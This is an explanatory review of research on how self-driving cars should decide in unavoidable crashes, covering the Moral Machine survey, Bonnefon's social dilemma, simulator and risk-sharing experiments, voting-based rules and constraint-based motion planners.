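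In the third survey, 259 people considered a car carrying them and another person, in some versions a family member. They approved less of sacrificing the passengers when one was a family member, though approval was still above the midpoint of the scale. Their median rating for how likely they were to buy the car was 19 out of 100 if it would sacrifice them and their relative, and 50 if it would protect them. In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among several crash programs. The program that kills its own passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a program for other people's cars, but only 33 as one to buy.

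Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly but everyone ends up worse off if they all do so. Suppose, hypothetically, that a million people each own a self-driving car and also walk, and that 100 times a year a car must kill either its one passenger or ten pedestrians. If every car minimises casualties, 100 people die each year, and each person's risk is 1 in 10,000. A buyer who switches to a car that protects its passenger removes her risk as a passenger. Her risk as a pedestrian stays the same, because it comes from other people's cars. Everyone therefore has a reason to switch, but if they all do, 1,000 people die each year and each person's risk rises to 1 in 1,000.

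The usual remedy is to make the better choice compulsory, as governments do with vaccinations for schoolchildren. Gogoll and Müller's single mandatory setting would do this for cars, but participants in the last two surveys disliked the idea. In the fifth, 376 people again rated the sacrifice as moral, with a median of 70, but average support for enforcing it by law stayed below the midpoint in every scenario. In the sixth, 393 people gave a median likelihood of 59 for buying a car without such regulation and 21 for buying one with it. Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that a law requiring cars to minimise casualties could increase deaths overall if it delayed the switch to safer vehicles.

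That conclusion depends on people doing what they said in a 2015 survey, before most of them could have ridden in a driverless car. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that the gap reflects early opinion on a new public issue and may not last. They also assume that people own their cars. Someone who hails a driverless taxi does not choose its crash program, although the company may still worry about losing passengers if its cars might sacrifice them.

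### The Moral Machine

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan then joined a larger team that wanted to compare many preferences at once across countries. In June 2016 the team opened the Moral Machine, a public website that eventually ran in ten languages. Visitors saw pictures of a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and chose between two outcomes, each of which killed a different group. A session had 13 of these dilemmas, and people could share a summary of their choices with friends, which helped the site spread. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. About 2.3 million people took part.

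The dilemmas varied nine factors. Six concerned the characters at risk: whether they were humans or pets, how many there were, and their age, gender, fitness and social status. The other three were whether the characters were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve to spare the characters. Each side had one to five characters, drawn from a cast of 20 that included a baby in a pushchair, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal and a cat. This produced about 26 million possible dilemmas.

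Awad and colleagues dealt with this by using conjoint analysis, a survey method that varies several features at once and then estimates how much each one matters. Take age. Each age dilemma set younger characters against the same number of older ones, matched by gender. The website decided at random which group was in the car's path, whether either group was inside the car, and who was crossing on red. Older characters were therefore no more likely than younger ones to be jaywalkers, and over millions of answers such differences evened out. If players still spared the young more often, age was the reason. The effect size is the difference between two probabilities:

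effect of age = P(spared, if younger) − P(spared, if older)

Because a passenger cannot jaywalk, Awad and colleagues used only dilemmas without crossing signals to compare passengers with pedestrians.

*The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) lists all nine effect sizes. The last column below follows from them because the player spares exactly one side in each dilemma, so the two probabilities add up to 1.

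| Players tended to spare | over | Effect size | Approximate share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | Pets | 0.58 | 79% |
| More characters | Fewer characters | 0.51 | 76% |
| Younger characters | Older characters | 0.49 | 75% |
| Pedestrians crossing legally | Pedestrians crossing illegally | 0.35 | 68% |
| Higher-status characters | Lower-status characters | 0.35 | 68% |
| Fit characters | Large characters | 0.16 | 58% |
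| Female characters | Male characters | 0.12 | 56% |
| Pedestrians | Passengers | 0.10 | 55% |
| Those who live if the car stays on course | Those who live if it swerves | 0.06 | 53% |

### What an effect size means

An effect of 0.49 for age means that players spared the younger group in about three quarters of the age dilemmas and the older group in about one quarter. It does not mean that 49% of people prefer to save the young. Very different patterns of opinion could produce the same figure. Every player might have chosen the young three times out of four, or half the players might always have chosen the young while the other half ignored age.

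Effect sizes also do not measure how much players value one life relative to another. Players spared the young about three times as often as the old, but this does not mean they think one young life is worth three old ones.

The figures also depend on which dilemmas the website showed. In their supplement, Awad and colleagues estimate that if they had also counted dilemmas with similar characters on both sides, the effects for species, age, gender, fitness and status would have been about half as large, and the effects for legality, swerving and being a passenger would have been larger. The ranking in the table therefore partly reflects the study's design, so an engineer could not use the nine numbers as weights in a cost function.

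### Differences between countries

Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by how similar their nine effect sizes were, and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Players in the Southern cluster also had a stronger preference for sparing women and fit people, and a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets.

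Some of these differences correlate with national conditions. Players from countries with greater economic inequality favoured high-status characters more, and players from richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less likely to spare jaywalkers. Awad and colleagues suggest that people in countries with weaker institutions are more used to seeing others break rules, but the correlation doesn't establish this.

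The contrasts between countries are easy to exaggerate. The project's website rescales each country's results so that the weakest preference among 117 countries is 0 and the strongest is 1. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) uses these rescaled scores, which for sparing more people are 0.68 for the United States, 0.53 for Mexico, 0.21 for China and 0.00 for Japan. Japan's zero means its players had the weakest preference of the 117 countries, not that they were indifferent to how many people died.

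### When people can ask for equal treatment

The Moral Machine did not let players say that a car should ignore gender. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether leaving out such an option affected people's answers. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how manufacturers should program cars, and randomly assigned them to one of two versions of the questions. One version forced a choice, as the Moral Machine had, and produced much the same results, with 87.7% choosing to save women over men. The other version also let people choose to treat both groups equally, and 97.9% did so when the question was about gender.

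Age and numbers divided people more. In the supplementary figures that Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair report, 96.1% chose children over elderly people when they had to choose between them. When they could also choose equal treatment, 77.3% did, and 22.2% still chose the children. On the question about numbers, 60.0% still chose to save more people, and 39.7% chose equal treatment.

In a reply published alongside the criticism, Awad and colleagues object that the first two answers mentioned killing, while the equal-treatment answer did not. They argue that fewer people would have picked equal treatment if it had been described, just as accurately, as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had already run a second study, of 843 Americans, in which the equal-treatment answer was that the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features.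 Support for equal treatment remained high for gender (92.6%) and status (84.7%) but was lower for age (61.1%). On lawfulness, 53.1% preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. The wording therefore explains some of the original result but not most of it.

Hölzer accuses Paulo and Kirchmair of misreading this second study, but he is probably wrong. On his reading, support for equal treatment on the question about numbers rose from 39.7% in the first study to 81.6% in the second, but Bigman and Gray say the results differed substantially only on lawfulness.

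Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from sliders that players could set after a session, one for each of the nine factors, with equal treatment at the midpoint. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, the preferences for humans, for more lives, for the young and for lawful pedestrians all stayed strong. For gender, fitness, swerving and the choice between passengers and pedestrians, the most common setting was equal treatment. Social status was the exception, because players had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but mostly asked for equal treatment on the sliders. This evidence is weaker than the number of people suggests, because each slider began at a position estimated from the player's earlier choices and, as Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair point out, people may not have wanted to contradict themselves.

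Neither side had told people what a car that treats everyone equally would do. It might choose at random, or it might stay on course. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that people want impartiality, meaning that personal characteristics do not influence the decision. Impartiality rules out certain reasons but does not determine what the car should do, so the car also needs a decision rule. Paulo and colleagues gave 102 people nine dilemmas in which the impartial answer was to stay on course, to choose at random or to alternate between the two kinds of victim. Participants chose the impartial answer 68% of the time overall. The rate was 76% when it meant staying on course, 67% when it meant choosing at random and 61% when it meant alternating.

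People chose the impartial answer in 90% of the gender dilemmas and 74% of those about status, but in only 41% of those about age, where the rest of the answers would have saved the child. Bigman helped to produce this result on age, which is closer to the Moral Machine's than to his own earlier one. The sample is small and the options differ, so the result does not settle what people think about age. But it suggests that some people who approve of equal treatment in the abstract change their minds when it means running over a child.

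### Who answered, and what the scenarios left out

Moral Machine players chose to take part, and among those who filled in the demographic survey, most were men, most had been to college, and they were typically in their twenties and thirties. To check how much this mattered, Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers to match census figures for gender, age, income and education. The order and direction of the effects stayed the same, except for the weak preference between passengers and pedestrians. Reweighting cannot correct for differences that the census doesn't record, and people who enjoy a game about fatal crashes may differ from others in such ways. Bigman and Gray's first study used samples that roughly matched the two national populations, and its forced-choice results were similar to the Moral Machine's, so the sampling is probably a smaller problem than the missing option.

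The dilemmas also left out uncertainty. Players knew exactly who was in the road and that the chosen group would die. Awad and colleagues accept that this certainty is technologically unrealistic, but say they needed it to keep the project manageable. Bonnefon's surveys also presented outcomes as certain. The results therefore do not show how much extra risk to a cyclist people would accept to make a passenger safer, so later researchers have run experiments with graded risks.

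Recent replications have not filled this gap. In *Event-related potentials reveal incongruent behavior of autonomous vehicles* (2025), Bertheau, Boetzel and Herrmann showed the original pictures to 34 people while recording their brain activity, and reproduced most of the behavioural findings. Participants still had to choose one of two groups, so the experiment confirms how people answer the original question but does not address Bigman and Gray's objection to it. Other researchers now use the 2018 results as a benchmark, including for language models, as in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026).

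### Turning votes into a decision rule

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) built a system that tries to make the choice these millions of people would make. It is for dilemmas that the car has no technical way to avoid and for which the law does not determine what to do. They built it in four steps.

1. They collected votes. They had 18,254,285 Moral Machine choices from 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each. They described every outcome by 23 numbers, such as how many girls or male doctors it involved and whether they were crossing legally.
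2. They modelled each voter. The program gives the voter a weight for every feature, and an outcome's score is the sum of its features multiplied by these weights. People are not perfectly consistent, so the model adds random noise. The probability that a voter prefers outcome x to outcome z is Φ(β·(x − z)), where β is the voter's list of weights and Φ converts a difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. The program picks the weights that make the voter's actual answers most likely.
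3. They averaged the weights of all 1.3 million voters into a single list. A car in an emergency has no time to consult a million models, but it can use one.
4. When a dilemma occurs, the car scores each available outcome with the averaged weights and takes the highest.

Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, if the averaged model describes the voters, the outcome with the highest score in this last step would also win an election, or tie for first, under nearly any reasonable voting rule. This includes rules that count only first choices and the Borda count, which awards points for every place in a voter's ranking. The designers therefore do not have to decide which voting rule is best.

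The averaging in step 3 is less innocent than it looks. Suppose three voters care about two features, the number of people saved and whether those people were crossing legally. Outcome A saves three jaywalkers, and outcome B saves one lawful pedestrian. The weights here are made up:

| | Weight per person | Weight for legal crossing | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
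| Voter 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Voter 3 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| Average | 0.47 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.67 |

Two of the three voters prefer A, but the averaged model picks B because the third voter's weight on legality is so large. In this model, a large weight means the voter answered very consistently, so people with rigid views get more influence than people who weigh one thing against another.

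Noothigattu and colleagues tested how often averaging changes the result. In 3,000 test dilemmas, the averaged model picked the same winner as a simulated vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time when there were two options, and 95.1% of the time when there were ten. Conflicts like the one in the table therefore seem rare in the real data. However, the test compared the averaged model only with the individual models, so it does not show that those models match the people, and 14 answers are few for estimating 23 weights. In simulations with only ten features, 30 answers per voter gave the right winner 84.3% of the time.

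Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and describe their system as a proof of concept. They also note that players may have been poorly informed or careless, that the features include gender and profession, which arguably should not count, and that the data do not include probabilities or degrees of injury.

### Whether a majority can justify a rule

Noothigattu and colleagues argue that a car needs some rule even though ethicists have disagreed for centuries, so an approximation that society agrees on is a reasonable substitute. They do not argue that a majority makes a decision right. They also cite a suggestion by Vincent Conitzer and colleagues that combining many people's views may work better than relying on one person's, because individual moral mistakes cancel out.

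Averaging many people's answers cancels out mistakes only if they point in different directions, so it preserves a bias that most people share. The Moral Machine's players favoured executives over homeless people in the dilemmas, then asked for equal treatment when they could set a slider. A system trained on the dilemmas would have learned the bias they rejected. The players also spared criminals less often than dogs, though hardly anybody would want a car on the road to do the same.

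Designers can remove such features, but then the decision no longer rests on the votes alone. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) points out that leaving race and ethnicity out of the Moral Machine was already an ethical choice. Bigman and Gray argue that a version forcing players to choose between black and white people might well reveal a racial bias, but that this would not mean anyone wanted racist cars. Anyone who decides that age may count but race may not is relying on a principle that did not come from the survey.

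The philosopher John Harris goes further and rejects the whole project. According to Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, he compares it to settling whether the world is flat by asking people which answer they would prefer. He also argues that the website collected thoughtless preferences from people playing a game, and that public morality develops slowly through history, culture and experience. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) raises a similar worry, that testing algorithms against the data uses survey answers as substitutes for moral facts.

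Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair reply that moral philosophers can be wrong just as majorities can, and that philosophers' intuitions about cases also shift with the order and framing of the questions. Some philosophers hold that a theory of justice should depend partly on what people ordinarily believe about justice. Democracies also regularly turn majority preferences into law, within constitutional limits. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair accept that a majority must not direct harm at a minority. For example, if 70% of a population is elderly and votes to save the elderly, the vote does not make it fair to sacrifice the young.

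Harris's comparison is also weaker than it looks. The shape of the earth does not depend on what anyone thinks, and nobody needs to consent to it. A rule for cars distributes danger among the people who have to live with it, so they have a right to be heard even if there is a correct answer. That right does not entitle them to the final word, and asking people to choose quickly between two pictures is a poor way of hearing them. A legislature at least has to give reasons and can change its mind after listening to the losing side.

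Awad and colleagues claim less for their results. They write that public preferences should not necessarily be the main basis for policy, but that policymakers need to know them because people may refuse to buy or tolerate cars whose rules they find unacceptable. This is easier to defend, though it fits awkwardly with the voting system that Awad, Dsouza and Rahwan helped to build. Some researchers want to combine lay intuitions with expert judgement. *Goodness behind a wheel* describes a "hybrid" method for doing this, and Paulo and Kirchmair take a similar approach.

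A regulator who follows majority opinion still has to decide which opinion counts, because people's preferences can conflict. Most of Bonnefon's participants thought it moral for a car to sacrifice its passenger for ten pedestrians, but on average they opposed a law requiring it and were less willing to buy such a car. On age, support for equal treatment ranged from 41% to 77% depending on how researchers described it, so a regulator who wants cars to ignore age cannot rely on surveys to justify it. The preference for saving more lives was more stable, as was the wish for cars to ignore gender. Surveys can reasonably help a regulator choose between rules that are defensible on other grounds, and they can show where a decision will need explaining. Germany's official ethics code requires cars to ignore age, for example, and Awad and colleagues expect a strong public backlash when a car following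 such a rule sacrifices children in a dilemma.

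## Experiments with simulated driving and shared risk

People answering a survey can take their time and don't have to steer. Psychologists have therefore also put people in driving simulators to see what they do when they must choose quickly. In other experiments, researchers have studied where people think a car should drive when a crash is possible but not certain, or how people judge ordinary driving in which nobody dies.

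### Steering in a headset

In *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017) used virtual-reality headsets to put 105 people in a simulated car on a suburban road, with a wall of fog ahead. Two obstacles came out of the fog, one in each lane, and participants, who could not brake, used the arrow keys to choose which one to hit. The 17 obstacles included objects, animals, people and groups, and in some trials one lane was empty. Each person had nine trials with a four-second time limit and nine with a one-second limit.

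Sütfeld and colleagues wanted to know whether a single number for each obstacle, its "value of life", could predict these choices. If obstacles A and B have values a and b, their model puts the chance that a driver spares A at

P(A spared) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

with small corrections for the lane the car started in and for any general preference for left or right. In the four-second trials, for example, the boy had a value of 2.76 and the man 2.12, so the model expects drivers to spare the boy 65.5% of the time.

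This scale correctly predicted 91.6% of choices in the four-second trials and 80.8% in the one-second trials. A model with a separate number for each of the 153 possible pairs did slightly worse, because 909 trials per condition are too few to estimate them all.

A simpler model that gave all individual humans one value, all animals another and all objects a third still predicted 91.2% of the four-second choices. Most of the scale's success therefore comes from drivers hitting objects rather than animals and animals rather than humans, a preference few would dispute. Its overall accuracy is little guide to how well it predicts choices between two people. For instance, the scale valued men slightly above women, but when a man and a woman appeared together in the four-second trials, drivers hit the man four times out of five.

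Sütfeld and colleagues suggest that a value scale could help a car choose between almost certainly killing a dog and taking a 5% risk of injuring a person. They say that models based on such a scale could include probabilities, but their data do not show how people would weigh those probabilities, because each lane in the experiment led to a certain collision or to none.

Another team from Osnabrück University used the same method to test particular moral choices. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (2017; journal version 2019), Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues analysed data from 189 people with an average age of 24. The car moved at 36 km/h, and everyone had four seconds to choose.

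When one adult stood in one lane and two, four or six stood in the other, no more than 12 of the 189 drivers hit the larger group. Drivers also tended to spare younger people. To check that drivers weren't just avoiding taller figures, the researchers had them choose between a child and a kneeling adult of the same height, and most still spared the child. Putting the single pedestrian on the pavement made little difference, and most drivers mounted it and hit that person to save two or more people in the road.

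In the last set of trials, one lane ended at a cliff and the other contained two to seven people. About half the participants drove off the cliff even to spare the smallest groups. In the best-fitting model, people generally switched to self-sacrifice when the group grew from four to five.

That looks more generous than the answers of the survey participants who wanted to buy a car that protects its passengers, but driving off a virtual cliff puts the driver in no danger. Some drivers also said afterwards that the car was too slow to kill anyone. One had driven into the group to stop the car before it reached the cliff. The experiment recorded this as sacrificing several people to save himself, although he expected injuries but no deaths. A steering experiment can show which lane people choose, but researchers have to infer why.

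### Why a quick choice makes a poor rule

Some one-second choices were mistakes. Sütfeld and colleagues estimated how many by counting how often drivers hit an obstacle when the other lane was empty. They did so in 2.8% of these trials with four seconds to respond and 12.0% with one second. The values of the obstacles also moved closer together under time pressure, covering half the range they had with four seconds. The researchers could not tell whether people's preferences had become less clear or people had made more errors in carrying them out. A car trained on the one-second choices would learn the mistakes as well as the preferences.

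More time can also change what people choose, and not always in the same direction. *Decision Making in Driving Moral Dilemmas*, a 2025 driving-simulator study of 31 students, found that participants with more time saved the larger number more often. The paper also cites two earlier simulator studies in which only about 43% did so, one of them with a time limit of about two seconds. In Faulhaber's headset study, the figure was about 94% or higher.

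*Moral judgment in realistic traffic scenarios* (Cecchini, Brantley and Dubljević, 2023) describes a preliminary study by Grasso and colleagues in which drivers under time pressure tended to hit a child who was crossing illegally rather than three pedestrians on the pavement or two workers in the other lane. Without time pressure, choices shifted sharply towards protecting the child. Extra time therefore seems to have favoured the child in this study, but the larger number of people in the experiment described above. The scenarios and equipment differed, so time may not explain the whole contrast, but the two results don't show a single human response that a programmer could copy.

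*How does the method change what we measure?* compared virtual reality with written descriptions of traffic dilemmas in two studies and found only minor differences in people's choices. The difference can be large in dilemmas that don't involve traffic. Sütfeld and colleagues cite an experiment on whether people would push a stranger off a footbridge to stop a train and save five others. About 10% of people who read about the case said they would, but up to 70% did so in virtual reality.

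Sütfeld and colleagues (2017) argued that moral judgements depend heavily on context, so a car's rules should follow decisions that people make in the same context. In a commentary on their paper, Keeling (2017) objected to inferring how manufacturers should program cars from how people judge. Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2018) replied that their experiment tested virtual reality as a method and whether simple models can describe human behaviour.

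The experiment largely succeeds as a test of method, but its own premise that context matters undermines it as guidance for a rule. If context matters so much, then so does the difference Nyholm and Smids pointed out between someone with seconds to act and people who plan a crash program well in advance. Sütfeld and colleagues themselves conclude that algorithms can make better decisions than people under high time pressure, which is a reason to base the algorithm on something other than people's fastest reactions.

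### Choosing how to share a small risk

Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, gave people time to think about a choice with uncertain outcomes. In December 2021 they showed 1,807 people in Germany a picture of a self-driving car travelling between two other road users. The sample was representative by age, gender and federal state. Participants could move the car sideways to any of 99 positions to show where they thought it should drive. A collision was very unlikely in any position, but moving the car closer to one road user made hitting that road user more likely, and any collision would kill everyone involved.

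Each participant saw one of 29 situations, which differed in how many people were in the neighbouring cars, whether a cyclist replaced the car on the right, and whether the self-driving car was empty or carried the participant.

The total chance of a collision was lowest in the middle, but on average people moved the self-driving car towards the neighbouring car with fewer occupants. For each extra passenger in the fuller car, they moved the self-driving car about 2.2 positions away from it if the self-driving car was empty, and 1.6 if they were inside. The difference between these figures could be due to chance.

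A made-up example shows how a participant inside the car may have to accept more personal risk to reduce the average number of deaths. Suppose the car on the left holds five people, the car on the right holds one, and the chance of hitting each from the middle position is one in a million. The participant's own risk of death is two in a million. A collision on the left kills six people, including the participant, and one on the right kills two, so a million such journeys would cause eight deaths on average. If the participant's car moves right, the chances might become 0.6 in a million on the left and 1.7 in a million on the right. The participant's risk then rises to 2.3 in a million, while the average number of deaths falls to seven.

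To check whether participants had moved off-centre because they misunderstood the picture, Krügel and Uhl invited some of them back and asked where their own risk was lowest. Of 108 people, 99 correctly said it was in the middle, so most participants in the main study probably knew they were accepting extra risk.

The cyclist got slightly more room than a car with one person in it, but the evidence for this is weak (p = 0.088). Every collision in the experiment was equally fatal to everyone, so the difference could not be due to the cyclist's frailty, which is the main reason for giving a real cyclist more space.

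Krügel and Uhl contrast their result with the social dilemma, in which people approve of cars that minimise casualties but would rather buy one that protects them as passengers. They suggest that people are more altruistic when they face a risk than when they face certain death, just as someone may enter a burning building to rescue a child if there is a chance of getting out.

This is plausible, but the two sets of results concern different questions. Krügel and Uhl asked the moral question of where the car should drive. Bonnefon and colleagues also got unselfish answers to the moral question, and the gap appeared when they asked about buying. Krügel and Uhl's participants did not have to choose a car to buy, and nothing happened to them if the yellow car on the screen crashed. The study shows that people still approve of sharing risk when they imagine being in the car, but not whether they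 would pay for such a car. Krügel and Uhl propose a harder test in which participants would lose money whenever "their" car had a collision.

Other experiments also find that self-interest influences people's moral choices without dominating them. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* describes earlier work by Frank and colleagues in which people who took the passenger's point of view were more willing to sacrifice a pedestrian than people who took the pedestrian's. Even so, most who took the passenger's view chose to sacrifice the passenger. In four experiments reported in *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2021), people programmed their own car to save either its driver or five pedestrians. Most saved the pedestrians, but their choices also depended on how high they thought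 the risk of injury was.

For someone writing a rule, the slider responses are better evidence than the headset responses, because participants using the slider judge calmly and before anything has happened, as a regulator would. Krügel and Uhl see an ethical opportunity in this, because a car can keep to the principle people chose beforehand, whereas a human driver's self-interest takes over in the moment. Participants heard only that the risk was very small, so their slider positions show which way they would shift it. The positions don't show how much extra risk to themselves participants would accept to remove a given risk to others, which is the number a cost function requires.

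### Character and rules in everyday traffic

Krügel and Uhl's participants knew nothing about the people in the other cars except how many there were. Cecchini, Brantley and Dubljević argue that this is typical of the field, and that experiments modelled on the trolley problem omit much of what people care about when they judge driving. They propose studying ordinary situations with the agent-deed-consequence (ADC) model. In this model, people judge the driver's character and intentions (agent), whether the action follows the rules (deed) and how things turn out (consequence). The three parts correspond roughly to virtue ethics, deontology and consequentialism.

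In one scenario, a car approaches a stop sign. The driver tends either to help or to harm other road users, stops or fails to stop, and either gets to work safely or collides with a truck. The eight combinations let researchers measure the effect of each factor separately. For example, a driver can stop correctly and still collide with the truck because it swerves into the wrong lane. The 2023 paper describes the design and a pilot with 125 people, and the results came later.

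In *Morality on the road*, Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues (2025) ran the first test of the model in traffic situations, using written scenarios. According to AlphaGalileo's *A New Test Can Help Driverless Cars Make ‘Moral’ Decisions*, the 274 participants all had advanced degrees in philosophy. All three parts of the model influenced their judgements.

*Goodness behind a wheel* (2026), a larger follow-up by the same group, reports less clear-cut results. In its first experiment, 457 professional ethicists read or watched driving scenes. In one, a caring or abusive parent driving a child to school either stops at a yellow light or speeds up to beat the red, and the child either arrives on time or misses school after a minor crash. In the second experiment, 146 students with no background in moral philosophy watched similar scenes on a 360-degree screen. Everyone rated how acceptable the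 driver's conduct was from 1 to 10. The table shows how much the driver's character, the action and the outcome each changed the average rating. The students also rated what society would accept, but the table uses their personal ratings.

| Comparison | Ethicists, text | Ethicists, video | Students, 360-degree screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good rather than bad character | +1.06 | +3.72 | +3.27 |
| Rule kept rather than broken | −1.37 | +1.66 | +0.88 |
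| No collision rather than collision | +1.97 | +0.13 (could be chance) | +0.73 |

Character mattered in all three columns. The effects of rules and outcomes depended on the format, and ethicists who read the scenes rated drivers who broke the rule more favourably than those who followed it. The researchers say they have no compelling explanation for this. Readers may have seen the violations as trivial, but the 2025 study found the expected effect with the same written scenarios and similar participants.

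Format also affected answers in *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, 2025). The study showed people traffic scenes as animations or simple drawings and asked which considerations should guide an automated car. Those who saw animations gave more weight to physical harm and vulnerability and less to damage to the car. Gros and colleagues avoided headsets because they wanted participants to judge as impartial observers rather than as the driver or a pedestrian.

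The ethicists' preferred moral theories made no detectable difference to their ratings. This gives some hope that people with different theories can accept the same rules. However, the worst outcome was a dented car and a missed day of school, and agreement may be harder when the stakes are higher.

The large effect of character is harder to apply to a self-driving car. The bad drivers in the videos included an abusive parent and a man who was violent to a stray dog, and viewers may have been condemning the cruelty more than the driving. A self-driving car has no private life to judge. Cecchini and colleagues reply that it does have a driving style, and cite a preliminary simulator study in which people's trust in a self-driving car varied with whether it drove aggressively or considerately. A car that brakes late at a crossing may seem rude even if it always stops. But the ADC experiments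 have so far shown viewers human drivers, and they have not separated the effect of driving style from that of the rest of a driver's character.

Participants judged the driver's decision after learning whether the driver had crashed, so they may have blamed drivers who were merely unlucky, a problem philosophers call moral luck. A car has to choose before the outcome is known. Pflanzer and colleagues accept that people should judge such decisions by their expected consequences. They also suggest scoring a car's character, deeds and consequences from 0 to 1 and weighting each score separately. The experiments cannot yet supply those weights, because the effect of keeping a rule changed from positive to negative when ethicists read a scene instead of watching it.

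## Planners that encode rules and priorities

Experiments have not yet established which weights a cost function should use, so some engineers try to rely less on weights. They turn moral requirements into constraints or rank them by importance, so that the car cannot trade a pedestrian's safety for a smoother ride.

### Duties as constraints and aims as costs

Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, write duties as constraints and other aims as costs, so that no gain elsewhere can justify breaking a duty. Their approach uses model predictive control. Many times a second, the controller predicts where different sequences of steering and braking would take the car over the next few seconds. It finds the sequence with the lowest cost that meets every constraint, carries out the first step, and then starts again with new sensor data. A simple cost for following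 a lane smoothly is

J = C₁ Σ e(i)² + C₂ Σ |δ(j+1) − δ(j)|

where e(i) is the car's distance from its desired path at each point in time, δ is the steering angle, and C₁ and C₂ are weights. A larger C₂ gives gentler steering but lets the car wander further from the path.

Gerdes and Thornton advise against putting collisions into the same formula with a weight a million times larger than the one on steering. Extreme weights can make the calculation unstable and produce violent steering, and they obscure the fact that avoiding a pedestrian simply matters more than steering gently. If the designer makes avoiding collisions a constraint instead, the car steers as sharply as it has to.

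Sometimes no trajectory meets every constraint, but the car must still follow one. Engineers therefore add slack variables, which measure how far a trajectory breaks each constraint, and penalise them heavily. Gerdes and Thornton use different penalties so that the car gives first priority to avoiding pedestrians and cyclists, then other vehicles, and then any other object. The car only has to recognise the type of object in front of it, which is easier than predicting injuries.

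However, this order does not depend on how bad each collision would be. A car that had to hit something would drive into an oncoming lorry at speed rather than brush a cyclist at walking pace. Gerdes and Thornton accept that their rules will sometimes lead to worse outcomes overall, and suggest that society might tolerate this in return for cars that clearly put human life first.

These planners penalize most traffic violations rather than forbid them, because human drivers regularly bend the law to keep traffic moving. Google's early self-driving cars had trouble at four-way stops because they waited for other drivers to stop completely, which many never did.

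In their simulated test case, an obstacle blocks the car's lane on a two-lane road with a shoulder. The car can stop, cross the line to pass on the left, or use the shoulder to pass on the right. If both lane boundaries are hard constraints, the car stops and waits, like the car at the fallen branch in Lin's example, which lengthens the obstacle for the traffic behind. If the boundaries are soft, its choice depends on the costs. The numbers below are made up, but they lead to the same choices as the simulations.

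| | Stop | Pass on the left | Use the shoulder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering and leaving the path | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Delay | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Crossing the boundary in a passing zone | 0 | 5 | 30 |
| **Total in a passing zone** | 50 | 9 | 34 |
| Crossing the boundary where passing is unsafe | 0 | 200 | 30 |
| **Total where passing is unsafe** | 50 | 204 | 34 |

The car passes on the left in a passing zone and uses the shoulder where a bend or hill hides oncoming traffic. If it detects an oncoming vehicle, the constraint against collisions rules out the left-hand path, regardless of the weight on crossing the line. The weights now only settle questions such as how long a delay justifies driving on the shoulder.

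Gerdes and Thornton simulate only this one scene, but Erlien and colleagues had already published experiments with the underlying control method on real test vehicles. Thornton (2018), in *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, later studied the more ordinary problem of how a car should control its speed near a pedestrian who may or may not cross. Her software adjusts the car's acceleration according to how likely it seems that the pedestrian will cross, and she tested it in a real vehicle on a closed course. *Coordinated Control Design for Ethical Maneuvering of Autonomous Vehicles* also builds ethics into model predictive control. It draws on principles of Protestant ethics and aims for clear rules and predictable motion, so that people can trust the car. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Objective Optimization Strategy Based on the IEEE Std 7000-2021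 Ethical Standard*, turn ethical principles into optimisation objectives for rescue robots.

### Ranking instead of weighing

Slack variables with different penalties rank priorities only approximately. Suppose the penalty is 1,000 for each metre the car enters a pedestrian's safety zone and 100 for each metre it enters another vehicle's. If the controller must choose between entering the pedestrian's zone by 5 centimetres, for a penalty of 50, and the vehicle's zone by 60 centimetres, for a penalty of 60, it will enter the pedestrian's zone, even though pedestrians are supposed to have priority.

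Lexicographic ordering prevents this. The planner keeps only the trajectories that do best on the most important requirement, chooses among those by the second, and continues down the list. Wang and colleagues applied this to road users in 2020. *Learning to Drive Ethically* (2025) describes their planner as ranking road users by priority and reducing the risk of hitting them in that order. The paper credits control methods of this kind with safety guarantees that engineers can verify.

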